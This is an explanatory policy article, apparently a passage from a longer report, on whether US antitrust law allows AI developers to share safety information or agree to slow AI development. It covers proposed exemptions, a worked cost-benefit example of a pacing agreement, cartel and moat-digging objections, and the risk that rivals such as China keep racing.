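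The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law. Their statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate capabilities or release dates, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

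AI companies disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no antitrust waiver, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government mediation or a waiver for some agreements to slow AI development. Both can be right, since sharing safety information carries less legal risk than agreeing to limit progress. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. New guidance from his department could reassure companies, but it wouldn't prevent lawsuits by states or private plaintiffs.

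Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take data. It was added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of Bloomberg's report, but Congress had not finalised the bill by late November. Even if the exemption passes in that form, it won't allow developers to agree on how fast to develop AI.

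If Congress set the same limit for every developer, the legal position would change, because each would be obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. Companies that had refused to cooperate would have to comply too. A White House accord without a law behind it would be weak protection for a pacing agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity even though officials might have known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

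Congress has proposals but has not passed such a mandate. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, published on 19 November, would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that voters cared about AI but what Congress would do was unclear.

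### Who gains and who pays?

When the two sellers in the earlier example fixed their prices, they gained $80 and their customers lost $80. A pacing agreement also harms customers, because they wait longer for better models. Developers may gain, since they can spend less on training and sell existing models for longer. But unlike a price cartel, the agreement could benefit the public by making a disaster less likely.

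Suppose a delay costs customers $20 billion in lost benefits and saves developers $5 billion, and a disaster would cost the public $1 trillion. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of that disaster.

| Fall in chance of disaster | Developers | Customers | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$5bn | −$20bn | 0 | −$15bn |
| 1 percentage point | +$5bn | −$20bn | +$10bn | −$5bn |
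| 3 percentage points | +$5bn | −$20bn | +$30bn | +$15bn |

The pacing agreement benefits society only if the chance of disaster falls by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the risk doesn't fall, the agreement works like a cartel, and developers gain at everyone else's expense. It will do little for safety if the companies waste the time it gives them. Developers gain the same $5 billion in every row, so their support for pacing doesn't show that it would make anyone safer.

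David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay. This is evidence against Sacks's claim, because investors who expected a profitable cartel would have bid the shares up. The evidence is weak, though, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, and companies that sell chips or data centres would lose business if training slowed.

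Critics also object that an agreement would protect the leading companies from new competitors. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

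How much an agreement protects the leading companies from competition depends on what it restricts. Expensive tests burden small companies most, but a limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders while others caught up. The risk to competition would also be smaller if a public body set the thresholds and required the expensive tests only for models near the limit.

### Rivals outside the agreement

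Companies in countries that never joined an agreement to slow down might catch up. If American developers were 12 months ahead of a Chinese rival and slowed to half speed while the rival continued at full speed, their lead would be gone in 24 months. They would have made 12 months of progress in that time, and the rival 24. The slowdown would give them 12 extra months for safety work, or only six if they started with a six-month lead. The lead would last longer if the rival depended on copying American models, since slower American progress would leave it less to copy.

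According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models. These measures could give American developers more time but make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

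Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing has dangers of its own. The United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the resulting AI. They argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that American racing could provoke it to try. If they are right, some American restraint could reduce the threat from China. But China's intentions could change during a slowdown that lasted years.

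The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but it can't show whether either country is secretly training a more powerful model. Checking this would require each country to let inspectors into its laboratories or find a reliable way to monitor the other's large training runs from outside.
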